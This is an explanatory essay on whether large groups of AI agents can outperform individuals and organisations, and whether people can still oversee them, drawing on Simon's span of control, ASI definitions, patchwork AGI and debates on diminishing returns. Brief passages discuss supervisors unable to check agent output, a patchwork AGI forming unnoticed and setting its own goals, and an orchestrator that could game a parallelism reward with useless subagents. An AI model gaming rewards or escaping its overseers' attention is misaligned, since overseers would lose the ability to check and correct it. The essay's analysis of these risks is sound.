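# Can Groups of AI Agents Outperform People, and Can People Supervise Them?

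## Groups of AI agents, human yardsticks and limited attention

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reacting to the results. Companies and researchers now run agents in groups of tens, hundreds or thousands that divide a task among themselves. Some researchers expect such groups to outperform individual people and, eventually, large organisations at most mental work. Under the patchwork AGI hypothesis, for example, general intelligence first arrives as a network of specialised agents rather than as one model. Others think extra agents mainly save time, because agents tend to make the same mistakes as each other and lose effort on coordination. There is also disagreement about whether people can control these groups, since one person can read only so much in a day, however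 many agents are running.

### Agents and four ways to arrange them

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a loop. The model reads a history that begins with the task, chooses an action (a tool call with particular settings) and receives an observation. The surrounding software adds the action and observation to the history, and the loop repeats. In symbols, h(t+1) = h(t) + [a(t), o(t)], where h is the history, a the action, o the observation, and the plus sign means "append".

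The history cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers measure the history in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A short word is often one token, and a long word several. When the history outgrows the window, the software removes part of it, and the removed text no longer influences the agent's choices unless the agent saved it elsewhere.

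Kim and colleagues count an agent that rereads and corrects its own work as one agent, because everything happens inside a single loop. An ensemble is a set of agents working on a common task, whether or not they exchange messages. If they do, it is usually called a "group" or "team". To produce a report on a company's finances, for example, one agent might search for filings and news, another extract the figures, another analyse them and the last write the text. Often an orchestrator decides how work passes between them. This is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements.

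| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | The financial report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No agent contacts another; each sends its output to a common collecting point | Each agent covers one division of the company alone, and a final step joins the pieces |
| Centralised | The orchestrator with each worker | The orchestrator assigns the searching, extraction, analysis and writing, and reviews what comes back |
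| Peer-to-peer (decentralised) | Every agent with every other agent | The four agents circulate findings and drafts over several rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each worker, and some workers with each other | The orchestrator assigns the work, but the analysing agent can query the extracting agent directly about an odd figure |

In the independent version that Kim and colleagues tested, the collecting step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them. If two agents give different revenues for the same year, both numbers can end up in the report. An orchestrator might notice the conflict, but it becomes a bottleneck because everything must pass through it. The arrangements also differ in how often they run the model. Four independent workers taking ten steps each make about 40 model calls. Three rounds of the same work under an orchestrator take about 120, plus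 the orchestrator's own calls, and three rounds of peer-to-peer discussion take about as many. A fair comparison at an equal computing budget (the total tokens, agent-hours or money allowed for a task) must therefore give each team member fewer steps than an agent working alone.

Dividing the work causes a subtler problem, which Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax". A single agent that has read the annual report still has the footnotes in its context window when it starts to write, provided they fit. In a team, the writing agent has only the extracting agent's message. If that message gives the revenue but leaves out a mid-year change of accounting method, the writing agent has no way to detect the change.

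How a task is divided also matters. If it is divided by stage, the writing agent can't start until the analysis is done, and the analysis can't start until the figures are ready. In the financial tasks that Kim and colleagues examined, the orchestrator divided the work by subject. One agent handled news and regulation, another handled the company's filings with the US securities regulator, and a third assessed the effects on the company's operations. The three could work at the same time. The single agent went through similar material in sequence and covered less of it.

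Some of the result can be checked by a verifier, a test or program that scores work without human judgement, such as a suite of software tests. Here, a script can confirm that assets equal liabilities plus equity, but no comparable script exists for the paragraph on the company's prospects. With a good verifier, even agents that never exchange messages can be useful together, because the user can run many attempts and keep the one with the best score.

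### Three human yardsticks

Saying that such a group "exceeds human performance" is ambiguous without specifying which humans. For the financial report, the group might be compared with a typical adult with no accounting training, a professional analyst, or a rating agency with a large staff and years to study the question. It could easily beat the untrained adult, roughly match the analyst and fall well short of the agency, so accurate headlines about these results could seem to contradict each other.

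In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) name the two ends of this range. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Systems that excel in a single domain, such as AlphaGo in the board game Go and AlphaFold in protein structure, do not qualify.

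For the upper yardstick, Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need a tenth of the time or less. The experts' work would amount to hundreds of thousands of person-years. The definition specifies 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more, and without some cut-off they could in principle match an ASI on any task by first building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI once a large group of people can no longer improve on what it does alone. They set it aside, partly because it suggests that people would have become obsolete, when people would still be needed to direct such a system towards results that they find worthwhile.

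This scheme has no label for the level of an individual expert. Genewein and colleagues write that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Their upper yardstick is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve. Real companies and research fields duplicate work, quarrel and lose information, so a group of agents that outperformed an existing company would have met a lower standard than ASI. Because AI abilities are uneven, success on one kind of task is weak evidence of a system's overall level.

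In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways an intellect might surpass the human one. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence, in the wording of the discussion site EA Forum, consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, as people are compared with other animals.

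Groups of agents are candidates for the collective form, but they can combine it with the other forms in a way that groups of people cannot. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy an AI system and its memory exactly, start and pause copies at will, run them faster on better hardware, and share one copy's experience with the rest. An operator can therefore pay for both more copies and faster ones. Much of the disagreement is about whether greater number and speed also produce quality.

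*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives a reason to doubt the advantage of groups. Someone searching the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel may finish only a little sooner than one. Collective intelligence needs tasks that can be split into parallel parts, and it has more communication overhead. The guide even suggests that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could. The obvious exception is a group whose members know different things, although one fast mind might also try varied approaches in turn. The argument is informal and leaves out the memory limits of real single agents.

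### Bounded rationality and the span of control

Human organisations have long faced the problem of combining limited minds, and Herbert Simon, an American political scientist, economist and AI pioneer, gave the standard account of it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a puzzle he met in Milwaukee in the 1930s. The school board and the public works department, which jointly ran the city's playgrounds, agreed on the aims but argued constantly over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared the return on an extra dollar for each. Simon concluded that they were unable to do this because nobody could measure those returns, and because one administrator saw a playground as green space while the other saw it as a place for children to play together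 under adult guidance.

From cases like this came bounded rationality, his account of decisions under limited knowledge, attention and computing power. The classical model asks a person to know every option, work out the consequences of each and compare them all on one scale. Simon's decision-maker searches. Options turn up one at a time, and the person takes the first whose value reaches an aspiration level, a standard of what would be good enough:

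choose the first option x for which V(x) ≥ A,

where V(x) is the option's value to the person and A the aspiration level. Someone selling a house in this way accepts the first offer above a set price and never has to estimate what all later buyers might have paid. The level itself moves, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce. Simon named the procedure satisficing.

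Organisations fit into the same account. People also make hard decisions tractable by dividing them among specialists, who are linked by communication and authority. Simon described large organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". Attention is the scarce resource in these organisations. In a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he argued that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it. A new computer or department therefore reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more of the information they used to receive than it sends out. By that test, an agent helps if it turns 300 pages of filings into one reliable page, but it adds to the load if it supplements the filings with forty pages of commentary, even if all forty are correct.

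The same scarcity limits how many subordinates, human or artificial, one supervisor can direct. This number is the span of control. Administrative theorists of the 1930s wanted it small, and V. A. Graicunas, in the volume by Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937), *Papers on the Science of Administration*, rested the case on the "span of attention" and on a formula in which working relationships multiply much faster than subordinates. (The nearest equivalent for people who operate machines is fan-out, the number of machines one operator can keep working effectively at once.)

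In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) argued that the advice to keep spans of control narrow, "say six", conflicts with equally sound advice to keep the number of layers low. His example was a small health department in which all eleven employees reported to one health officer. Appointing a head nurse and a chief inspector would spare the officer a great deal of detail but add a layer of management between the staff and a decision. In a large organisation with narrow spans, a matter between two employees has to go up to their common superior and come back down as an order, but widening the spans weakens the superior's control. Simon noted that advocates had proposed three, five and even eleven as the right number without explaining how they arrived at it.

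Simon was equally critical of the advice to specialise, because it does not settle whether nurses should each cover a district or each cover one kind of nursing. Anyone dividing up the financial report has a similar choice between splitting it by stage and splitting it by subject. Simon's later work on nearly decomposable systems, where most interaction happens within parts rather than between them, is relevant to which divisions need little coordination.

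All of this applies to computers too. In the Nobel lecture Simon wrote of the limited computational powers of "men and computers", and in *The Sciences of the Artificial* Simon (1996) held that finding the true optimum in real-world problems is impossible with or without computers. The AI methods he described there also settled for good-enough answers. AI has changed enormously since, but an orchestrator still has a context window. If fifty workers each return 20,000 tokens, the orchestrator has a million tokens to take in before it can compare the reports. It can ask for summaries and lose detail, read only some of the reports, or appoint sub-orchestrators and add a layer. Simon's health officer had much the same options. But engineers can enlarge a machine's working memory and speed up its processing, as Genewein and colleagues stress, while the memory and processing speed of the person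 at the top stay the same.

### Performance and control

The dispute over groups of AI agents comes down to two questions. The first is on which tasks, and at what cost, a group does better than a single agent with the same computing budget, an expert, or a large organisation. The second is how many agents people can direct while still noticing when something goes wrong and being able to stop it. Genewein and colleagues treat both questions as open. They say it is unclear for which kinds of problems groups outperform their members, and that growing bureaucracy may quickly cancel out the gains. They also call for research on how people could steer very large groups that work far faster than people and produce more material than anyone could read in full.

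Whether a group of agents performs well and whether people can control it are separate questions. A group might forecast defaults better than any rating agency while its nominal supervisor had no idea which of its sources were wrong. A group that did no better than a single agent could still produce more than the supervisor could check, because the amount of checking depends on how much the agents produce and hardly at all on how good it is. Conversely, five agents that wait for a person to approve every step may be entirely safe to run but slower than that person working alone. The two questions also need different evidence. Task scores, at a known cost, help measure performance, whereas a test of control has to count the errors that supervisors catch and miss, and measure the time they have left to act.

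## The view that groups of AI agents will outperform people

Researchers who expect groups of AI agents to outperform people have several reasons. If correct, some of these reasons would show that a group can outperform a whole organisation, while others would show only that it can outperform one person or finish sooner.

### The precedent of human organisations

Groups of people can already do more than any one of their members. A hospital, for example, treats more kinds of illness than any one doctor could. If AI agents combine in a similar way, a group of them should be more capable than its best member.

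AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys evidence on how groups of people compare with individuals. Groups can gain by having more members (ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one), by specialising and teaching each other, and by pooling judgements, so that members catch one another's mistakes or random errors cancel out. Groups did better than individuals in most of the seven studies it covers, which date from 1924 to 2015. In Shaw's 1932 experiment, groups of four solved reasoning puzzles much more often than people working alone. On the two puzzles that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected them was usually not the one who had proposed them.

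Groups do not always outperform individuals. In a 1938 study, they were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study of a game like twenty questions, pairs beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. A 2010 study found that a group's results across different tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence.

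AI Impacts calls the survey incomplete, and its evidence supports only the modest claim that a small group often beats one of its members. A group of four also uses four person-hours for every hour it works, and AI Impacts reports no comparison with one person given the same total time. A reader commenting below the survey disputes the larger claim that corporations are already superintelligent, arguing that outsiders can often see a company's mistakes for years before it corrects them, and that its share price may jump on the day it finally dismisses the chief executive.

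### From one capable agent to very many

Suppose that one agent matches one person. More computing power then buys more such agents, with no need to recruit or train anyone. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast this could go by tracking "effective compute", which treats an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra hardware. They multiply three yearly growth factors:

1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25,

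which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth is a factor of 10 billion. For every agent that runs today, there could then be more agents than there are people.

The estimate assumes that all three trends continue for a decade, and growth in spending is the least likely to last. At 2.5 times a year, annual spending on hardware would be about 9,500 times higher after ten years, more than the world economy could pay. Genewein and colleagues therefore also give a figure that leaves out spending growth. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost roughly $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. At that slower rate, the money that runs one agent today would run about 16,000 agents in seven years and 65,000 in eight, which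 matches the headcount in their definition of ASI.

Even the slower figure depends on two further assumptions. The first is that algorithms will need less computing power to run as well as to train, and the evidence on running them covers a shorter period. The second is that the available computing power will go into running more copies. Genewein and colleagues point out that more capable models may each need much more of it, and that developers may use a large share for research or simulations instead.

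The last step, from the number of agents to their ability, is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level agents, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short of ASI. That seems right for work that splits into separate pieces, such as checking a million contracts. But 65,000 agents working on a single hard problem might all try the same few ideas. The arithmetic supports a claim about volume and speed, but whether the agents would outperform an organisation depends on how well the copies work together.

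### Firms made of copies

Agents may work together better than employees do. People exchange information slowly, so large organisations need layers of managers to collect and condense it. Genewein and colleagues note that agents can exchange information much faster and may all be copies of one model, so that they pursue the same goal. An AGI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, and the organisation would need fewer layers. Genewein and colleagues also consider a decentralised version, in which agents coordinate through prices and auctions.

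The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the centralised version much further in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. Patel first argues that a company with one AI equal to its best engineer could run a million copies, each with the same skills and unwritten know-how. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

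Management changes even more in Patel's scenario. Google's human chief executive cannot oversee its roughly 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every software change and answer every customer. Because the copies share the same goal, none pursues a private interest at the firm's expense. A central AI would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned, through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations or edits to its own weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing power for the AI chief executive alone, to simulate how regulators or rivals would respond to thousands of possible strategies.

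A successful AI firm could also copy itself whole, vary the copies and keep the ones that did best. Ordinary companies cannot copy their culture into a new company, because it resides in particular people.

This is the most direct argument that groups of agents will outperform organisations, and the most speculative. Patel was only 25% confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The argument assumes AIs that can do basically anything a person can, and it requires a way to merge what thousands of copies have learned without losing much. Today's groups of agents already use one of the three methods Patel suggests, written summaries, but these lose detail.

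An AI chief executive could also talk to every employee more easily than it could listen to them all. If it received 200,000 reports, it would face the same problem as Simon's health officer, on a larger scale. Patel's solution is to run more copies of the chief executive, but each copy would then know different things, and something would have to reconcile what they know. In a footnote, he suggests that limited communication between agents may even be useful, because it forces them to compress information into insight. He also expects that a very large firm would still need profits and losses to correct it, since its internal plans could drift away from what customers want.

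### Patchwork AGI

The patchwork AGI hypothesis holds that agents that each fall short of general intelligence could reach it together, whereas the automated firm needs AGI before it can start. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note that individual models are uneven and may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem, then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers also give agents different tools and supporting software, so each agent becomes better at some work and often worse at the rest. If agents can find each other and pass on tasks, each task can go to the agent that does it best. Shared standards make this easier, such as the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different developers exchange messages.

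Cost supports the same conclusion. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so a business will usually buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market of many specialised agents, in which general intelligence is a property of the whole market. That intelligence might emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at matching tasks to agents.

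They credit an earlier version of the idea to Eric Drexler, whose Comprehensive AI Services model dates from 2019. In their account of it, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each limited to its own task, than from a single all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues add a concern with safety, because nobody might notice when a patchwork AGI had formed. (People might even be part of it, doing narrow jobs for a network that set its own goals.)

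Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs to watch for. The main one is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions of agents complete, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents exchange messages and look for stable, tightly connected clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores". Since there may be no clear moment of arrival, Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching trends as well as thresholds.

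The main sign is hard to apply because it depends on what the single agent is given. In Tomašev and colleagues' example of the financial report, from the previous section, a single agent with all the group's tools might also be able to write the report if all the agents use the same model and the material fits into its context window. Genewein and colleagues, who share an author with the patchwork paper, write that specialisation in current groups is often superficial because developers give the same general model different instructions. In such groups, the gains come from working in parallel.

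Single models have also become more general since Tomašev and colleagues wrote. They cited a limit for most models of software tasks that take a person under three hours, whereas Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-driven conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. The case for specialists now depends more on cost than on gaps in what one model can do. Even at its strongest, the hypothesis is only that the network would match an individual person across most tasks. It gives no separate reason to expect the network to then overtake a large organisation.

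### Diversity and the Hong–Page theorem

Other researchers value differences between agents because those differences make the search for new ideas more thorough. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs will come from varied groups of agents rather than one superintelligent model. They say a varied group tries more approaches, is slower to settle on a wrong answer, and can let some members take risks while others stay cautious.

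Singer and Garzino Demo's example of settling on an answer too early is the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, so most researchers turned to excess acid. A few kept looking for bacteria, and evidence in the 1980s proved them right. Singer and Garzino Demo infer that groups of agents should sometimes work in separate clusters that do not see each other's progress. In Patel's firm, by contrast, every copy immediately learns what the others have learned, so an early mistake would spread as easily as a correct idea.

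Singer and Garzino Demo base the claim that variety can matter more than individual skill on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In the theorem's model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one solution is the best. A problem-solver starts at one solution and moves to better ones until it gets stuck. A group works as a relay, with another member taking over whenever one gets stuck, until nobody can improve the solution.

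Suppose four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Solver X can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but cannot improve on 3, so it averages 3.75 over the four starting points. Solver Y can only get from 3 to 4, so it averages 2.75. Two copies of X still average 3.75 because both get stuck at 3, but X and Y together always reach 4.

Hong and Page proved a general version of this. They assumed that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point, that every other solution can be improved by some solver in the pool, and that one type of solver is better on average than the rest. Then, if the pool and the group are large enough, a randomly chosen group does better than an equally large group of the best individual performers.

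The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that these assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. If every imperfect solution has some solver that can improve it, a large enough random group will include all the solvers it needs to reach the best solution. The best performers in a very large pool, by contrast, are all copies of one solver, and Hong and Page assumed that every solver gets stuck somewhere. The theorem therefore gives no guidance on how much skill a real group of five should give up for variety. Its solvers can also always tell a better solution from a worse one, so in effect they have a perfect verifier, which many research questions lack.

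The losing team in the theorem is still a useful warning for AI, since a group of agents built on one model resembles a team of clones. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make such agents differ. The easiest is to add randomness to their outputs, and the next is to give them different roles, such as economist and political theorist. The deepest is to use models with different training data or designs. They doubt that telling one model to criticise itself is enough, because the critic will usually have the same gaps in knowledge. Researchers would need to measure whether different models really make different mistakes.

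They also expect variety to cause little friction in AI groups, unlike in human teams, because agents with different methods do not resent each other. But agents are still subject to the coordination tax that Kim and colleagues describe. The diversity argument gives good reason to expect that a varied group will beat its best member on problems with many dead ends. It gives much less reason to expect that the group will beat a human research field, which already has such variety.

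In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the broadest claim of this kind. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier leaps came from larger groups of primates, then language, then writing and bureaucracy. Each leap produced a group that knew more than its members. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and even more agents working together in shifting groups. An agent with a hard problem might create a small society of copies of itself, and a copy that got stuck might create a society of its own.

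The experimental evidence from Evans and colleagues comes from single models. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate between different points of view as they work on a problem. Encouraging this "society of thought" made the models more accurate, and the debates become more common even when training rewards only correct answers. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it does not show that the arguing parties must be separate agents. If one model can produce the debate by itself, a group may add little except speed, unless its members know different things. The historical part of the essay does concern organisations, but the successor that Evans and colleagues expect is a mixture of people and agents, which would not show that agents alone outperform people.

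### Training agents to cooperate

All of these arguments depend on agents cooperating well, which until recently developers tried to achieve with written instructions. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, predicted that training would replace this practice. In Anthropic's Claude Research, a system that sent out several agents to search for information, the instructions set the agents' roles and how many to use for each kind of question. Epoch AI compared this with telling language models to "think step by step", which users no longer needed to do after developers trained models to reason. Developers could likewise train agents to decide for themselves how many helpers to create, how to divide the work and what to do when two helpers interfere with each other.

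Even with fixed roles, Claude Research scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research test and cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the score reflects the benefits of both teamwork and a larger computing budget. Epoch AI acknowledged that some customers would not pay for this, and that large gains require tasks whose parts share little context. It believed most economically relevant tasks are like this but called the actual proportion an open problem.

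Developers have since moved in the direction that Epoch AI predicted. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator that can create up to 100 subagents. During training, the model received a reward of the form

r = r(perf) + λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish),

where the first term is for the quality of the result, the second for working in parallel and the third for finishing. Moonshot changed the weights λ₁ and λ₂ over the course of training. An orchestrator could in principle earn the second term by creating subagents that do nothing useful, so Moonshot also used a measure that separates real parallel progress from padding. It has not published the full method, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

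Training can also work without an orchestrator. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), each agent learns both how to act and how strongly to bid for the next turn, and the highest bidder acts. In a game where the goal was to make an iron pickaxe, a "smith" agent won a turn with a bid of 0.8 and built a crafting table, while the "logger" and "miner" took the turns that suited them. In the game, robot navigation and online research, groups trained this way did better than a single model with comparable further training. Adding agents after training improved the results.

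OpenAI has applied the idea at the largest scale. In September 2026 interviews summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. This was difficult at first because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

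In one interview, abridged and translated into Chinese by 林 (2026) as *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*, Brown objects to fixed arrangements because subagents usually cannot talk to each other. A subagent that does not understand its task must either stop and ask the orchestrator or guess. OpenAI instead gives agents little more than the ability to send a message at any time, which goes straight into the recipient's context window. The agents then organise themselves, and layers with something like middle managers have appeared. OpenAI does give them some guidance on sensible communication, and the models were also trained on a great deal of text about how people organise work.

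These results show that developers can train agents to cooperate and that the groups are useful, but not that a group can do what a single agent could not do with more time. In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown describes multi-agent work mainly as a way to avoid waiting. Brown explains that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so it helps to let many agents think at once. Brown adds that this is less efficient because no single agent has all the context. Even for the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI solved with 10,000 agents, Brown gives less than a tenth of the credit to the multi-agent method and most of the rest to the strength of the underlying model.

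## The view that more agents add speed more than ability

Several sceptics hold a more general version of Noam Brown's opinion about the Navier–Stokes result. They accept that a large group of agents finishes sooner than a small one, but doubt that it can solve many problems that a small group, or one agent with more time, could not. If they are right, running 65,000 agents would get far more work done without making the work much better.

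### More problems or harder problems

An extra agent can raise a group's throughput, the number of problems it solves in a day. It can also help the group solve a harder problem than it could before. More agents can check more contracts, but if checking a contract requires answering a legal question that no agent understands, a hundred agents may do no better than one.

Speed and ability are harder to separate for problems that an agent solves only occasionally. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and over 99.9% for 1,000. If the chance is zero, more attempts don't help. Extra agents can therefore solve some harder problems, provided their attempts really differ and something can pick out the right answer.

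Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, which fit the sceptical view fairly well. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and later gains were much smaller. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer, so the additional agents mostly produced the result sooner. Something similar may be true of the Navier–Stokes run. Brown had no evidence that it needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not checked, because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

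There is evidence that groups can add ability. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without fixed roles share their findings through a common folder while they worked on unfamiliar puzzles. A team succeeded as often as four times as many agents working separately, and reliably solved one task that no single agent could. The benefit depended on ample computing power and a clear measure of progress. Without these, separate agents sometimes did better. Sceptics can therefore claim only that groups seldom add ability, or that the gain soon levels off.

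### Naam's argument from diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam makes that weaker claim in detail in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He disputes a forecast about recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Some forecasters expect this loop to cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI ability, partly because a data centre could run millions of AI researchers at once. Naam replies that the number of agents measures only how many researchers someone ran, not how much each extra one contributed.

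Forecasters have had to assume how much adding researchers speeds up research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which assumes a larger effect. In their model, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast from the same starting level.

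Naam compares these assumptions with a range of possible returns, from highest to lowest. In the highest case, doubling the input more than doubles the output. Next come linear returns, then power laws, in which output grows as the input raised to some power below 1. With a power of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and with a power of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in input adds the same fixed amount. Under sub-logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the total may reach a ceiling.

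These differences look modest for small groups but become very large for big ones. The table shows the arithmetic in the same unit as Naam's chart, the gain from going from one agent to ten. The last row is only an illustration, in which each tenfold increase in agents adds half as much as the previous one.

| Returns to more agents | Total gain with 100 agents | Total gain with a billion agents |
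|---|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies output by 2.6 | 25 | 111 billion |
| Linear | 11 | 111 million |
| Power law, power of 0.5 | 4 | 15,000 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 9 |
| Sub-logarithmic, halving each time | 1.5 | just under 2 |

According to Naam, the clearest evidence shows that larger teams' gains on hard problems fall in the bottom two rows. That is why his extrapolation to a billion agents is many orders of magnitude below the forecasters' models.

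He adds a figure from inside OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. The gap is large, but it is a weak measure of what agents contribute. A shortage of computing power could have limited the number of experiments however good the agents were, and counting experiments doesn't show whether the choice of experiments improved.

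The comparison between data and models is also weak because they measure different things. The forecasters' assumptions are about research output, such as papers or the pace of software improvement, while the experiments mostly measure scores on hard tasks. No score can rise above 100%, so a curve may flatten because scores are nearing that limit. Much AI research also consists of separate experiments, where throughput matters most. Naam connects test scores to research output with a further premise, that self-improvement will need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, which parallel agents do not seem good at producing. He presents this as his expectation, and the data on group size do not test it. Someone who thinks that AI advances mainly through many small improvements could accept all his curves and still expect an explosion.

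### How strong the returns have to be

A simple version of the standard growth model shows which kinds of diminishing returns would stop an explosion. Let S be the quality of AI software and N the number of researchers, human or artificial:

growth rate of S = N^λ / S^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of software improvement. At lower values, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate or obstruct each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

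Once AI does the research, better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. If N rises in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes S^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates when λ is greater than β and slows when λ is smaller.

Forecasters can estimate λ/β from history. If growth was steady while people did the research, software quality must have grown λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that faster growth in software quality than in research inputs is therefore a sign that an explosion is possible. Forethought judges that software quality has probably grown faster than its research inputs.

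This partly answers Naam. Human researchers also get in each other's way, so the historical ratio already includes ordinary power-law losses. An explosion requires AI researchers to work in parallel about as well as human ones did, but it does not require linear returns.

If returns are logarithmic, with log N in place of N^λ, the growing difficulty of finding improvements eventually outweighs the growth in research output, whatever the value of β. Naam likewise says that logarithmic returns cannot sustain the loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. Suppose that percentage is 50. Successive doublings then need 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 units of research, while a research workforce with logarithmic returns might produce 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units a year. The second doubling takes less time than the first, but the fifth takes slightly longer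 than the first, and every later one takes longer still.

A hard limit on how much research can usefully run in parallel would have a similar effect. If only 1,000 agents can work productively on a question, the next million add nothing until the limit rises. Epoch AI adds such a limit and asks how fast better technology would raise it. Forethought itself names two practical obstacles of this kind. A fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and developers have to train each new generation of models before they can use it.

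### From a hundred agents to a billion

The answer therefore depends on how performance changes as groups grow, and groups of up to 100 agents provide little evidence of that. They cover only the first two of the nine tenfold increases between one agent and a billion.

Suppose one agent scores 1 and ten agents score 1.26. A power law with a power of 0.1 predicts 1.58 for 100 agents, and a logarithmic curve predicts 1.52. Ordinary variation between test runs could easily hide that difference. At a billion agents, the power law predicts 7.9 and the logarithmic curve 3.3. Such data would rule out linear returns on the tasks tested, since linear returns would have given ten agents a score of 10. They could not show whether the gains continue slowly or stop.

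One curve may also not hold over the whole range. A billion agents might organise themselves in ways that 100 cannot, for example by having thousands of small teams try unlikely approaches. They might equally suffer from congestion that never appears in a group of 100.

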